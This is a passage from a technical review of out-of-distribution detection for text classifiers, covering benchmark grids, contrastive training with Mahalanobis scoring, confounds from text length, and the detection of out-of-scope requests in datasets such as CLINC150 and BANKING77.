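| WMT16 | 100% / 0.58 | 44% / 0.85 | 65% / 0.83 |
| Mean | 88.4% / 0.542 | 30.5% / 0.884 | 43.0% / 0.887 |

A detector that guesses at random would have to flag 95 percent of the reviews to catch 95 percent of the outside texts, so a FAR95 of 100 percent is worse than guessing. The bag-of-words model reached 100 percent on three datasets, and its AUROC of 0.17 on 20 Newsgroups means it was usually more confident about a newsgroup post than about a film review. Two models that averaged word vectors did nearly as badly there, with AUROCs of 0.19 and 0.30. Convolutional networks, also an older design, did better with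 the same word vectors, scoring 0.74 and 0.64.

Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the older models were often more confident on outside texts than on reviews, but they don't explain why. Text length is plausibly part of the reason. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) gives average lengths of 19 for SST-2 and 289 for 20 Newsgroups. If a bag-of-words model adds up one weight per word, and the weights of neutral words are small and random, the gap between its two logits grows roughly with the square root of the number of words. A post 15 times as long as a review would then have a gap about 3.9 times as large. If the review's gap were 1.5, its top probability would be 82 percent, while the post's gap would be 5.85 and its top probability 99.7 percent, even though the post contains no more evidence of sentiment.

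Text length can't be the whole explanation, because averaging word vectors divides by the number of words and so removes the effect of length. Perhaps some of the headers, numbers and technical terms in newsgroup posts happen to push the classifier towards one label. The choice of reference also matters. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier also averaged word vectors, and it did very well when the familiar reviews were longer than the unfamiliar ones.

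The pre-trained models beat chance on every dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that diverse pre-training data and the pre-training task itself may both contribute, and say that higher accuracy alone does not explain the result. The quantity of text does not fully explain it either, since BERT learned from roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the GloVe word vectors in some of the weaker models came from about 840 billion.

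RoBERTa has a very slightly higher mean AUROC than BERT Large, but it raises false alarms on 43.0 percent of reviews, compared with 30.5 percent for BERT Large. Almost all of the difference in false alarms comes from Multi30K and WMT16. On the Multi30K captions, RoBERTa's AUROC is only two points lower than BERT Large's, but its FAR95 is 38 points higher.

FAR95 depends on the hardest few outside texts. If RoBERTa is very confident about slightly more than 50 captions in 1,000, catching 95 percent of the captions means flagging many ordinary reviews too, even if the other captions keep the AUROC high. On captions, RoBERTa and the bag-of-words model both had a FAR95 of 61 percent, although RoBERTa's AUROC was 0.89 and the bag-of-words model's was 0.77. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, so it isn't clear how much of the 38-point gap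 would remain after retraining.

### A grid of references and outsiders

A result for a single reference might depend on some peculiarity of SST-2, so Zhou and colleagues extended the test to four references. These are the sentiment datasets SST-2 and IMDB; 20 Newsgroups, where the classifier names the subject of a post; and TREC-10, where it sorts questions into six types according to the answer they ask for. Each reference serves in turn as the ID data, and the datasets for other tasks are OOD. RTE, WMT16, Multi30K and MNLI (another dataset of sentence pairs) serve only as OOD data. This gives 26 pairs of ID and OOD datasets.

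The grid never pairs SST-2 with IMDB. Zhou and colleagues count an input as OOD only if its true label lies outside the trained classes, and both datasets have the labels "positive" and "negative". A classifier trained on one can usually label the other's reviews correctly, so Zhou and colleagues see no reason for it to reject them. They cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent for this rule, but that paper's test sets only partly follow it. The withheld newsgroups and Reuters subjects do, but the product reviews and critics' snippets have sentiment labels and would not count as OOD.

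The rule also explains why some datasets are used only as unfamiliar inputs. WMT16 and Multi30K have no classes to train a classifier on. The sentence-pair datasets have classes, but these cover every possible relation between two sentences, so it is hard to say what would fall outside them.

Zhou and colleagues applied the rule by reading the label descriptions and inspecting samples by hand, but some cases are still open to doubt. For example, a newsgroup post complaining about a broken hard disk is negative in the ordinary sense, even though nobody gave it a sentiment label. Deciding that neither sentiment label applies to such a text depends more on the task its dataset was made for than on the text itself.

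### Training for tighter clusters

Zhou and colleagues wanted a detector that needs no out-of-distribution examples for training or for choosing settings. Their method changes how the classifier is trained, then measures distances in the resulting embedding space.

The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}}$$

The first loss is cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct label. The second is a contrastive loss, which compares the texts in each training batch with one another. It uses texts from different classes as substitutes for ID and OOD texts, in the hope that a model that separates positive and negative reviews well will also separate unfamiliar texts from both. Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 and tried two contrastive losses.

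**The supervised contrastive loss** works on embeddings scaled to length 1, written $z$. For a batch of $M$ texts, with $P(i)$ the other texts of the same class as text $i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scl}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i^\top z_a/\tau}}$$

The product $z_i^\top z_p$ is the cosine similarity of two texts, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss falls as a text becomes more similar to other texts in its class, relative to the rest of the batch. The temperature $\tau$, here 0.3, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

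In a batch of two positive and two negative reviews, the loss is $\log 3 = 1.10$ if all four embeddings point the same way. It falls to 0.07 when the embeddings within each class coincide and the two classes are at right angles. Turning the classes to face opposite directions would lower the loss by less than another 0.07, so training does little to push them further apart. Zhou and colleagues saw this as a weakness because they wanted as much room as possible between the classes.

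**The margin-based loss** uses ordinary squared distances between the unscaled embeddings $h$. With $N(i)$ the texts from other classes and $d$ the number of coordinates,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{dM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \lVert h_i - h_p\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n \in N(i)} \max\left(0,\; \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n\rVert^2\right)\right]$$

The first inner sum pulls texts from the same class together, and the second pushes texts from different classes apart if their squared distance is below the margin $\xi$. There is no good way to tune $\xi$ without OOD data, so Zhou and colleagues set it to the largest squared distance between any two texts from the same class in the batch.

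Suppose the positive reviews in a batch lie at (3, 4) and (0, 4) and the negative ones at (−3, 4) and (−1, 4). The squared distance is 9 between the positive reviews and 4 between the negative ones, so the margin $\xi$ is the larger value, 9. Of the four pairs with different labels, only (0, 4) and (−1, 4) are closer than the margin, with a squared distance of 1, so the loss pushes only those two apart. It also pulls all four reviews toward the other review with the same label. When every pair with different labels is at least as far apart as the widest pair with the same label, the loss only makes the clusters tighter.

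After training, the method computes a Mahalanobis distance from the embeddings that feed the output layer. Tighter clusters help because this distance divides by the spread of the familiar texts. In the earlier example, the motorcycle question scored 37 and a film review scored 1. If training halved every review's distance from its class mean and left the question where it was, the variances would fall to a quarter. The review would still score 1, but the question would score 148. However, nothing in the training loss keeps the question in place, so only an experiment can show whether unfamiliar texts stay outside the shrinking clusters.

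Zhou and colleagues fit the class means and the covariance matrix on the small ID validation set. SST-2 has 872 validation texts, while the large version of RoBERTa has embeddings with 1,024 coordinates, so there must be directions in which the validation texts don't vary at all. The covariance matrix therefore has no ordinary inverse, and the method uses a pseudo-inverse, which gives those directions no weight. An unfamiliar text that differed from the reviews only in those directions would not look unusual.

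### Near-perfect detection, and where the gain comes from

The main experiment used the large version of RoBERTa, with results averaged over five training runs. Each cell in the table below shows AUROC, then FPR95 (the share of OOD texts missed). Each column is for one of the four references.

| Training loss and score | SST-2 | IMDB | TREC-10 | 20 Newsgroups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
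| Cross-entropy, MSP | 0.889 / 61.3% | 0.947 / 40.6% | 0.981 / 7.6% | 0.946 / 30.5% | 0.941 / 35.0% |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 0.969 / 18.3% | 0.998 / 0.7% | 0.990 / 2.7% | 0.983 / 7.3% | 0.985 / 7.3% |
| With supervised loss, Mahalanobis | 0.964 / 26.6% | 0.996 / 2.0% | 0.992 / 1.9% | 0.979 / 11.6% | 0.983 / 10.5% |
| With margin loss, MSP | 0.897 / 49.2% | 0.939 / 46.3% | 0.976 / 6.5% | 0.909 / 32.6% | 0.930 / 33.7% |
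| With margin loss, Mahalanobis | 0.999 / 0.6% | 1.000 / 0% | 0.993 / 0.4% | 0.989 / 6.0% | 0.995 / 1.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the score rather than the loss. Replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary fine-tuned model cuts the average FPR95 from 35.0 to 7.3 percent. Adding the margin loss lowers it to 1.7 percent, which is a smaller absolute gain but still a large relative one. The margin loss barely improves MSP, as one would expect if it mainly tightens the clusters. With the supervised loss, the Mahalanobis distance performs slightly worse on average.

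In the results for individual pairs, how similar two datasets seem to a person is a poor guide to which outside texts a particular detector will miss. With SST-2 as the reference, newsgroup posts were the easiest outside texts for MSP, which accepted 52 percent of them. They were the hardest for the Mahalanobis distance on the same model, which accepted 40 percent of them but only 6 percent of Multi30K captions. After training with the margin loss, the Mahalanobis distance accepted none of the newsgroup posts.

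The gain from the margin loss did not depend much on its details. With the Mahalanobis score, the average FPR95 was 2.8 percent when the loss measured distance by the sum of absolute differences and 3.0 percent when it used cosine. The loss also helped other pre-trained models, lowering the average from 21.5 to 8.1 percent for the small version of BERT and from 9.3 to 2.0 percent for the small version of RoBERTa.

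Other groups have not matched these figures. When Chen and colleagues reran the margin method on the small version of RoBERTa, they got an average FPR95 of 12.5 percent, six times the original figure. But they trained on 6,920 SST-2 examples instead of the original 67,349, trained for half as many epochs (passes through the data), and used SNLI instead of MNLI. Any of these differences could explain the higher figure.

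Even the plain Mahalanobis distance gives different results in different papers. With SST-2 as the reference, Zhou and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.969, and Chen and colleagues reported 0.919. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) reported 0.863, with a standard deviation of 0.123. All three papers tested the same basic detector on the same film reviews, though their models and outside datasets differed. The near-perfect result therefore applies to one training recipe, and anyone who wants to use the method should expect to check it again on their own model.

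### Averaging over words and layers

Chen and colleagues found a way to improve the distance that takes less computation. RoBERTa processes a text in a stack of layers (12 in the small version), and each layer produces one vector per token. The usual embedding is the last layer's vector for a marker at the start of the text. Fine-tuning adapts this vector to the classification task, so the vector may lose information that is irrelevant to the label but could help detect an unfamiliar text.

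Their method, Avg-Avg, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and averages all the vectors instead. For a text of $n$ tokens and a model of $L$ layers, with $h_i^j$ the vector of token $j$ in layer $i$, the new embedding is

$$P = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_i^j$$

The Mahalanobis distance is then computed on $P$ as before. On Zhou and colleagues' grid, with SNLI replacing MNLI, this method cut the average FPR95 from 17.4 to 3.1 percent without extra training. SST-2 was the hardest reference for the usual embedding, and its FPR95 fell the most, from 48.8 to 10.7 percent.

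Both kinds of averaging help. In a first trial with SST-2 against 20 Newsgroups, the usual embedding had an AUROC of 0.905. Averaging the tokens of the last layer raised this to 0.932, averaging the start marker over all layers raised it to 0.943, and doing both raised it to 0.9999. Chen and colleagues call this trial exploratory, and the pair also belongs to the benchmark on which they report their main results, so their choice of method wasn't entirely independent of the test data. However, when they searched the test data for the best combination of layers for SST-2, it beat the plain average by only 0.3 points of AUROC, so the exact choice of layers doesn't seem to matter much. Average AUROC rose by 1.0 point for the small version of BERT and by 4.7 points for ALBERT, a lighter relative of BERT.

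Chen and colleagues tested what the average preserves by training small classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from its embedding. With Avg-Avg instead of the usual embedding, accuracy rose from 48.6 to 91.3 percent for predicting sentence length and from 74.9 to 88.4 percent for detecting swapped words. The classifiers also predicted grammatical properties, such as the depth of the syntax tree, more accurately. The researchers conclude that the average retains general linguistic information that fine-tuning removes from the last layer.

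### What else separates the datasets

A detector could score near-perfectly on the grid without recognising when none of its labels applies, because the datasets differ in much more than their labels. TREC-10 consists of questions, so a rule that flagged every text ending in a question mark would separate most of it from film reviews. Each text in the sentence-pair datasets joins two statements, Multi30K texts describe photographs, and newsgroup posts read like correspondence. Chen and colleagues report average lengths of 230 for IMDB, 289 for 20 Newsgroups, and between 10 (TREC-10) and 48 for the other five outside datasets, so flagging short texts might do very well when IMDB is the reference.

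Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a detector that uses only trivial features such as length or punctuation, and there appears to be no such published baseline for the grid. Without one, it is hard to say how close a detector could get to an AUROC of 0.99 without a language model.

Text length may affect detection results. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) reports that SST-2 is the hardest of its far-OOD datasets, probably because its texts contain few words. Likelihood-based scores use the probability that a language model gives to the text itself. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* links exceptionally low AUROCs with these scores to the fact that 20 Newsgroups texts are much longer than those in SST-2 and RTE.

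Text lengths help to interpret Chen and colleagues' own comparisons. The table shows the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance with each embedding, with average text lengths in brackets.

| Reference | Outside texts | Usual embedding | Avg-Avg |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (19) | 20 Newsgroups (289) | 0.905 | 0.9999 |
| SST-2 (19) | IMDB (230) | 0.699 | 0.976 |
| SST-2 (19) | Customer reviews (20) | 0.755 | 0.823 |
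| News, 5 subjects (30) | News, 36 other subjects (29) | 0.834 | 0.838 |
| CLINC150 requests (8) | Unsupported requests (9) | 0.976 | 0.979 |

Chen and colleagues read the last four rows as evidence that averaging helps with background shift and hardly at all with semantic shift. Text length explains the pattern just as well. Both large gains occur on outside texts more than ten times as long as the reference texts, and they come from the embedding that makes length easiest to recover. Averaging also helps on customer reviews, which are as short as SST-2 texts, so it must add something besides information about length. These comparisons can't separate the effect of length from that of style, because IMDB reviews and newsgroup posts differ from SST-2 in both.

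Length cannot explain the whole grid, either. WMT16 texts have an average length of 22 and SST-2 texts 19, yet Zhou and colleagues' best detector separated them almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0.5 percent. The plain Mahalanobis distance also separated newsgroup posts less well than WMT16 texts, the reverse of what a length detector would do. The WMT16 result doesn't show whether the detector responds to the missing film-review label or to the different genre, because the two always change together in the grid.

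Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the genre stays the same. They withheld one randomly chosen class of TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups, trained on the rest and tested whether the detector could find texts from the missing class, averaging the results over five trials. The detector can't pick out these texts by the question format of TREC-10 or the conventions of newsgroup posts, because the training texts share them.

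| Score | TREC-10, one class withheld | 20 Newsgroups, one class withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 0.737 / 56.5% | 0.764 / 80.7% |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 0.755 / 56.1% | 0.772 / 74.1% |
| With margin loss, Mahalanobis | 0.766 / 61.3% | 0.785 / 72.7% |

No method reached an AUROC of 0.80. The best detector accepted 73 percent of the posts on an unknown subject, although it had accepted only 6 percent of texts from other tasks when 20 Newsgroups was the reference. Its AUROC of 0.785 is not far above the 0.75 that Hendrycks and Gimpel got in 2016 from averaged word vectors. The comparison is loose because the two tests withheld different numbers of subjects, but it suggests that the rapid progress on the grid was mostly in telling one kind of text from another. Another hint is that Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose sentence encoder not fine-tuned on the reference task, did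 better on Chen and colleagues' grid (11.5 percent FPR95) than the fine-tuned RoBERTa with its usual embedding.

The withheld-class test is harsh because some newsgroups cover similar subjects, and even a human reader could mistake a post from one for a post from another. An AUROC below 0.80 may therefore partly reflect ambiguous texts. Still, the test presents an unknown subject in a familiar kind of text, which is much closer to the voucher request sent to the flight-booking system than a photo caption among film reviews is.

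The closest thing to a direct test of length used a different set of tasks. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) examined scores computed from the internal layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with ordinary messages as the reference and, for example, spam as the OOD class. Saghir sorted the texts into bands of similar length and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each band that contained both. One score combines how widely a text's token vectors scatter with how far its representation moves between layers. Its AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 after matching. On jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its restrictions, it fell from 0.836 to 0.455, slightly worse than guessing.

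Other scores still performed well after the texts were matched for length. One based on the Mahalanobis distance fell only from 0.890 to 0.828 on spam, and another distance score rose from 0.828 to 0.848. A high AUROC on texts of unequal length therefore may or may not be due to length, and only a length-matched comparison can show which. Matching also changes the set of texts being tested, and just 30 percent of the spam-task texts remained for the last of these scores. The work is a single-author preprint and did not use classifiers fine-tuned on film reviews.

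Saghir's second result shows how distance can fail as a score. On matched texts from a hate-speech dataset, a classifier trained with labels separated hateful from ordinary texts with an AUROC of 0.644, but distance from the reference, computed from the same features, gave 0.444. A group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the sum of two terms, one for how far away its centre is and one for how widely its members spread around that centre. The hateful texts had a slightly more distant centre (a difference of +0.38) but clustered much more tightly (−2.08), so on average they were nearer to the reference mean than the ordinary texts. When the outside texts come from another task, their centre is probably distant enough that tight clustering does not matter. If they come from a closer class, a very uniform group might look more familiar than the reference texts themselves.

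Saghir's matching procedure could run on Zhou and colleagues' grid without new models, but it would work better for some pairs than for others. SST-2 reviews have about the same average length as WMT16 and SNLI texts, so the procedure could probably match most of them. An average IMDB review is nearly 18 times as long as an average Multi30K caption, and few captions, if any, would fall into the same length band as a full review. For such pairs, an AUROC of 1.000 can't show whether the detector responded to the subject, the style or the length.

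## Requests a voice assistant was not built to handle

For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) paid people to write unfamiliar texts instead of borrowing them from other datasets. Their dataset, now known as CLINC150, contains 23,700 short requests to a virtual assistant. Of these, 22,500 express one of 150 intents from ten domains, such as banking, travel and small talk. The other 1,200, which they call out-of-scope, ask for something that none of the intents covers. The out-of-scope requests are similar in style to the others, so the shift is semantic.

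### Writing unfamiliar requests on purpose

Larson and colleagues first asked crowd workers for questions and commands they might give an assistant on a given topic, then grouped the results into intents by hand. Other workers, paid 20 cents per task, rephrased requests or wrote what they would say in a given situation. Each intent ended up with 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. All of a worker's supported requests went into the same set, so that the test set would not contain near-copies of training requests by the same person.

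Workers wrote some of the out-of-scope requests by mistake, when they were trying to write a request for one of the 150 intents but produced one that matched none of them. They wrote the rest in response to prompts about topics from Quora, Wikipedia and similar sources, with at most four requests per prompt. Only about 69 percent of the responses to these prompts were out-of-scope, so people who knew all 150 intents had to check them. The dataset has 100 out-of-scope requests for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and requests from the same prompt are always in the same set.

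| Domain | Intent | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Transfer | "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" |
| Utility | Text | "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" |
| Kitchen and dining | Food expiration | "is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator" |
| None | Out-of-scope | "create a contact labeled mom" |
| None | Out-of-scope | "how are my sports teams doing" |
| None | Out-of-scope | "what's the extended zipcode for my address" |

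Larson and colleagues removed capital letters and final punctuation, so a detector can't use question marks as a cue. Length is also little help, according to Chen and colleagues' averages. The assistant has to distinguish requests it can handle, such as texting somebody's mother, from similar ones it can't, such as saving her number.

### Three ways to reject a request

Larson and colleagues compared three ways for a classifier with $K = 150$ intents to reject a request:

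- **A trained out-of-scope class.** The classifier learns a 151st class from out-of-scope examples, and the system rejects a request when $p(K+1 \mid x)$ is the highest of the 151 probabilities.
- **A confidence threshold.** The classifier learns only the 150 intents, and the system rejects a request when $\max_k p(k \mid x)$ falls below a threshold $\delta$. This is the MSP score in another form.
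- **A separate binary classifier.** One model decides whether the request is in scope, and a second model picks the intent if it is.

The table gives the results for BERT, which had the highest in-scope accuracy in nearly every comparison. Out-of-scope recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system rejects.

| Way of rejecting | Out-of-scope training data | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
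|---|---|---|---|
| Trained class | 100 requests | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Trained class | 250 requests | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | none | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Binary classifier, 1,000 in-scope requests | 250 requests | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Binary classifier, all in-scope requests | 250 requests and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

BERT picked the right intent for about 24 in 25 supported requests but failed to flag at least 4 in 10 unsupported ones. Rasa, a platform for building assistants, caught the largest share of unsupported requests, 66.0 percent, when its training data included 250 unsupported examples, but its accuracy on supported requests was only 90.9 percent. FastText, a shallow network that averages word embeddings, caught 9.7 percent with 100 such examples.

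The trained class of unsupported requests is hard to learn because its examples have so little in common. Different ways of asking for a money transfer resemble one another, but training on a question about sports results barely helps a model recognize a question about postcodes as unsupported.

The way the threshold was chosen probably also contributes to its low recall. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best validation score over all intents, counting out-of-scope as one more intent. The validation set has 3,000 supported requests and 100 out-of-scope ones. If the score is plain accuracy, a stricter threshold that rejects 30 correctly classified supported requests (1 percent) has to catch 30 more of the 100 out-of-scope requests to break even. Yet Larson and colleagues consider a missed out-of-scope request the worse error, because the user gets a completely wrong response,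 whereas a false alarm only prompts the user to try again.

BERT may therefore have ranked the requests much better than a recall of 52 percent suggests. Chen and colleagues' high AUROC on CLINC150 is some evidence for this, although they used a different model and a different score.

### Large language models and the price of high recall

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, trained the small version of RoBERTa on CLINC150 with an out-of-scope class of 250 examples. Its recall on out-of-scope requests was 58.1 percent, about the same as BERT's seven years earlier. They also gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose language model, the list of intents and the option to answer "oos", with no training examples. It rejected 85.6 percent of the out-of-scope requests, which Rodrigues and Vas attribute to the model's world knowledge.

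Claude also rejected many more requests that it should have accepted. Rodrigues and Vas report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which makes it possible to work out the precision:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

RoBERTa's F1 of 73.0 percent corresponds to a precision of about 98 percent, and Claude's F1 of 85.0 percent to about 84 percent. These figures imply that RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 11 of the 4,500 supported requests in the test, and Claude about 158. If 1 percent of 100,000 requests were out of scope, RoBERTa would catch 581 of those 1,000 and wrongly reject about 240 supported requests, while Claude would catch 856 and wrongly reject about 3,500.

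RoBERTa rejected very few supported requests, so it could have been set to reject more. Rodrigues and Vas don't report what its recall would be at Claude's false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from world knowledge. Claude also chose the right intent less often than RoBERTa, with an in-scope accuracy of 89.2 percent against 96.0, and took about a second per request, compared with 2.4 milliseconds.

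Löwe and Silcock's *Agentic Clustering* (2026) reports better results for another language-model system, which rejected 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests and only 96 of the 4,500 supported ones. However, the system had written its own list of intents by studying the requests it would later classify, which a newly launched assistant couldn't do. Its mistakes show that accuracy depends heavily on how that list is worded. It accepted "what is the cashback rate for my credit card" as a question about a rewards balance. It also rejected a request to unfreeze a bank account because its description of the relevant intent mentioned only asking why an account was blocked. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that language models got worse at rejecting out-of-scope requests as the list of intents grew longer and each intent became broader.

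### Unsupported requests inside a familiar domain

A bank's assistant will probably get more banking requests that it can't handle than questions about sports. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests and found only 4 about banking and none about credit cards, so the dataset mostly doesn't test whether a classifier can detect unsupported banking requests. Earlier work, such as *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020), trained classifiers on single domains of CLINC150 but tested them on the same general out-of-scope requests.

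Zhang and colleagues made a harder test by withholding intents from training. From the 15 intents in each of CLINC150's "Banking" and "Credit cards" domains, they withheld 5 that closely resembled some of the remaining 10. For example, the banking classifier learned the intent for asking how much a bill is but not the one for asking when it is due. They also used BANKING77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 finely divided intents, and withheld 27 at random. For all three datasets, they used CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests as the comparison group.

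The researchers fine-tuned five pre-trained models on 5 or 10 examples per intent, with no out-of-scope examples, and rejected requests when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall on development data. Under this rule, out-of-scope requests count as much as all in-scope requests combined, far more than they did in Larson and colleagues' test.

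The table shows in-scope accuracy, then out-of-scope recall, for RoBERTa, which was the best of the five models in general.

| Examples per intent | Unsupported requests | Banking | Credit cards | BANKING77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same domain | 83.8% / 78.4% | 64.5% / 86.8% | 43.0% / 83.1% |
| 5 | Other subjects | 83.8% / 97.0% | 81.2% / 96.7% | 62.1% / 93.9% |
| 10 | Same domain | 76.6% / 86.4% | 81.0% / 83.9% | 59.7% / 79.1% |
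| 10 | Other subjects | 89.2% / 95.6% | 87.5% / 94.6% | 70.3% / 94.0% |

Banking with five examples gives the clearest comparison because in-scope accuracy is the same in both tests. RoBERTa missed 21.6 percent of the unsupported banking requests and 3.0 percent of the requests on other subjects. In the other columns, the same-domain requests also lower in-scope accuracy, because the stricter threshold needed to catch them rejects more supported requests.

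Recall alone can hide this. ELECTRA, another of the five models, caught slightly more of the same-domain banking requests than of the others (89.4 against 87.3 percent with five examples), but its in-scope accuracy was 64.8 percent with the same-domain requests and 75.5 percent with the others.

Zhang and colleagues also report precision, which exaggerates the difference on the two CLINC150 domains. For RoBERTa on Banking with five examples, precision was 78.6 percent with same-domain requests and 92.9 percent with the others. Both figures imply that the system wrongly rejected about 75 of the 500 supported requests, but the test contained only 350 same-domain requests, compared with 1,000 of the others. With 1,000 same-domain requests and the same error rates, precision would have been about 91 percent.

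The test is too easy in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each kind of unsupported request using development examples from the intents they had withheld. The engineers of a working assistant couldn't do this. The CLINC150 half is also unusually hard, because the researchers deliberately chose confusing intents to withhold. But the gap remained on BANKING77, where they withheld intents at random.

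Training RoBERTa on all the available examples, instead of five per intent, made it more confident about the same-domain requests it should have rejected. Two contrastive learning methods, similar to the training Zhou and colleagues used on film reviews, did not bring promising improvement either.

To test whether shared words such as "bill" and "pay" caused the confusion, Zhang and colleagues blanked out the five words that each confusing pair of intents shared most often. Most of the pairs stayed confusing. One request became "i ___ to ___ what day i ___ to ___ my water ___", and RoBERTa still assigned it to the intent about the size of a bill, with a confidence of 0.84. Zhang and colleagues call such results surprising, but they seem less so given that a person could also guess that the request concerns a water bill, and the classifier had only one intent about the contents of a bill.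 Training had never required it to distinguish an amount from a date, because none of its training intents differed in that way.

### Four levels of distance

Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, replace the division into two kinds of request with a scale. OpenAutoNLU is an open-source library, published in March 2026, that chooses and trains text classifiers automatically. Its scale adapts the near, far and distinct groups of *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*:

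1. Close-OOD inputs come from withheld classes in the same broad category as the trained classes.
2. Mid-OOD inputs come from withheld classes in other categories of the same dataset.
3. Far-OOD inputs come from another dataset, such as general assistant requests for a banking classifier.
4. Very-far-OOD inputs are random strings of letters that imitate words.

How far out-of-distribution (OOD) an input is depends on the data it is compared with. CLINC150's requests are close to one another, but other researchers use them as far-OOD inputs for classifiers of newsgroup posts.

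Arshinov and colleagues tested the library on four sets of user requests, with and without OOD examples in training. When they included OOD examples, they added one for every two familiar examples. They report F1 scores, either averaged over the familiar classes or calculated for the OOD class.

| Dataset | Familiar classes, without / with OOD training | OOD class, without / with OOD training |
|---|---|---|
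| BANKING77 | 0.912 / 0.905 | 0.433 / 0.362 |
| HWU64 | 0.890 / 0.893 | 0.378 / 0.276 |
| MASSIVE | 0.876 / 0.875 | 0.515 / 0.471 |
| SNIPS | 0.921 / 0.928 | 0.761 / 0.782 |

Arshinov and colleagues don't break the scores down by level, so readers can't tell whether the library misses withheld classes or gibberish. The close level also seems to be missing from the test. According to the main text, the four levels have equal shares, but the appendix on sampling lists only the other three, with the withheld classes chosen at random regardless of category. If the appendix is right, two thirds of the OOD inputs were gibberish or came from another dataset, and the kind of request that Zhang and colleagues found hardest appeared only by chance.

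The differences between datasets are also hard to interpret. The number of OOD inputs in each test depends on the size of a single large class, so their share shrinks as the number of classes grows. If the OOD group is as large as one familiar class, a detector that catches 90 percent of OOD inputs and flags 3 percent of familiar ones would have an F1 of 0.87 with 6 familiar classes and 0.53 with 50. SNIPS has 7 intents and the other datasets have dozens, which may be why its scores are the highest.

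Comparisons within a dataset are fairer, and in three cases out of four, adding OOD training examples lowered the OOD score. This is unexpected, because those examples came from the same three levels as the test inputs. Arshinov and colleagues take the result as a sign that their method works well without such examples. However, for datasets of this size, the library uses a variant of the Mahalanobis distance and sets its threshold using generated gibberish, so even the runs "without" OOD training used examples of one of the test levels.

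A difference between the share of OOD texts in training and in the test could also explain the result. A classifier trained on one OOD text for every two familiar ones will flag too many inputs as OOD if OOD texts are rarer in the test. SNIPS, which has the fewest classes and therefore the largest share of OOD inputs, is the only dataset where OOD training helped.

### What known outsiders can teach a classifier

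Larson and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that out-of-scope examples can help. Raising their number from 100 to 250 increased BERT's recall by 19 percentage points and lowered its in-scope accuracy by 0.2 points. The training and test requests came from different prompts, so BERT had to apply what it learned to new topics. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey of image models, calls it essential that OOD classes used in training not reappear in the test, and this experiment meets that requirement. However, the same team collected both sets in the same way, and actual users may ask for other things.

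The kind of example seems to matter more than the quantity. In Larson and colleagues' tests of the binary classifier, BERT caught 40.4 percent of out-of-scope requests when its training set included 14,750 Wikipedia sentences, against 46.5 percent with a smaller training set. A network on top of ready-made sentence embeddings caught 32.4 percent with the larger set and 52.8 percent with the smaller one, while three weaker models did better with the larger set. The two sets also contained different numbers of supported requests, so the Wikipedia sentences may not account for all of the difference. They may have been poor examples because a classifier can separate encyclopedia sentences from spoken requests without learning which requests the assistant supports.

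Li, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, had ChatGPT write out-of-scope requests that closely resemble supported ones. Classifiers missed these more often than general out-of-scope requests. Training on them improved the detection of both kinds, which suggests that training on difficult examples helps with easy cases more than training on Wikipedia sentences helps with difficult ones. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) creates artificial out-of-scope examples without needing texts that resemble supported requests. It mixes the embeddings of supported requests that have different intents, which yields points between the known classes.

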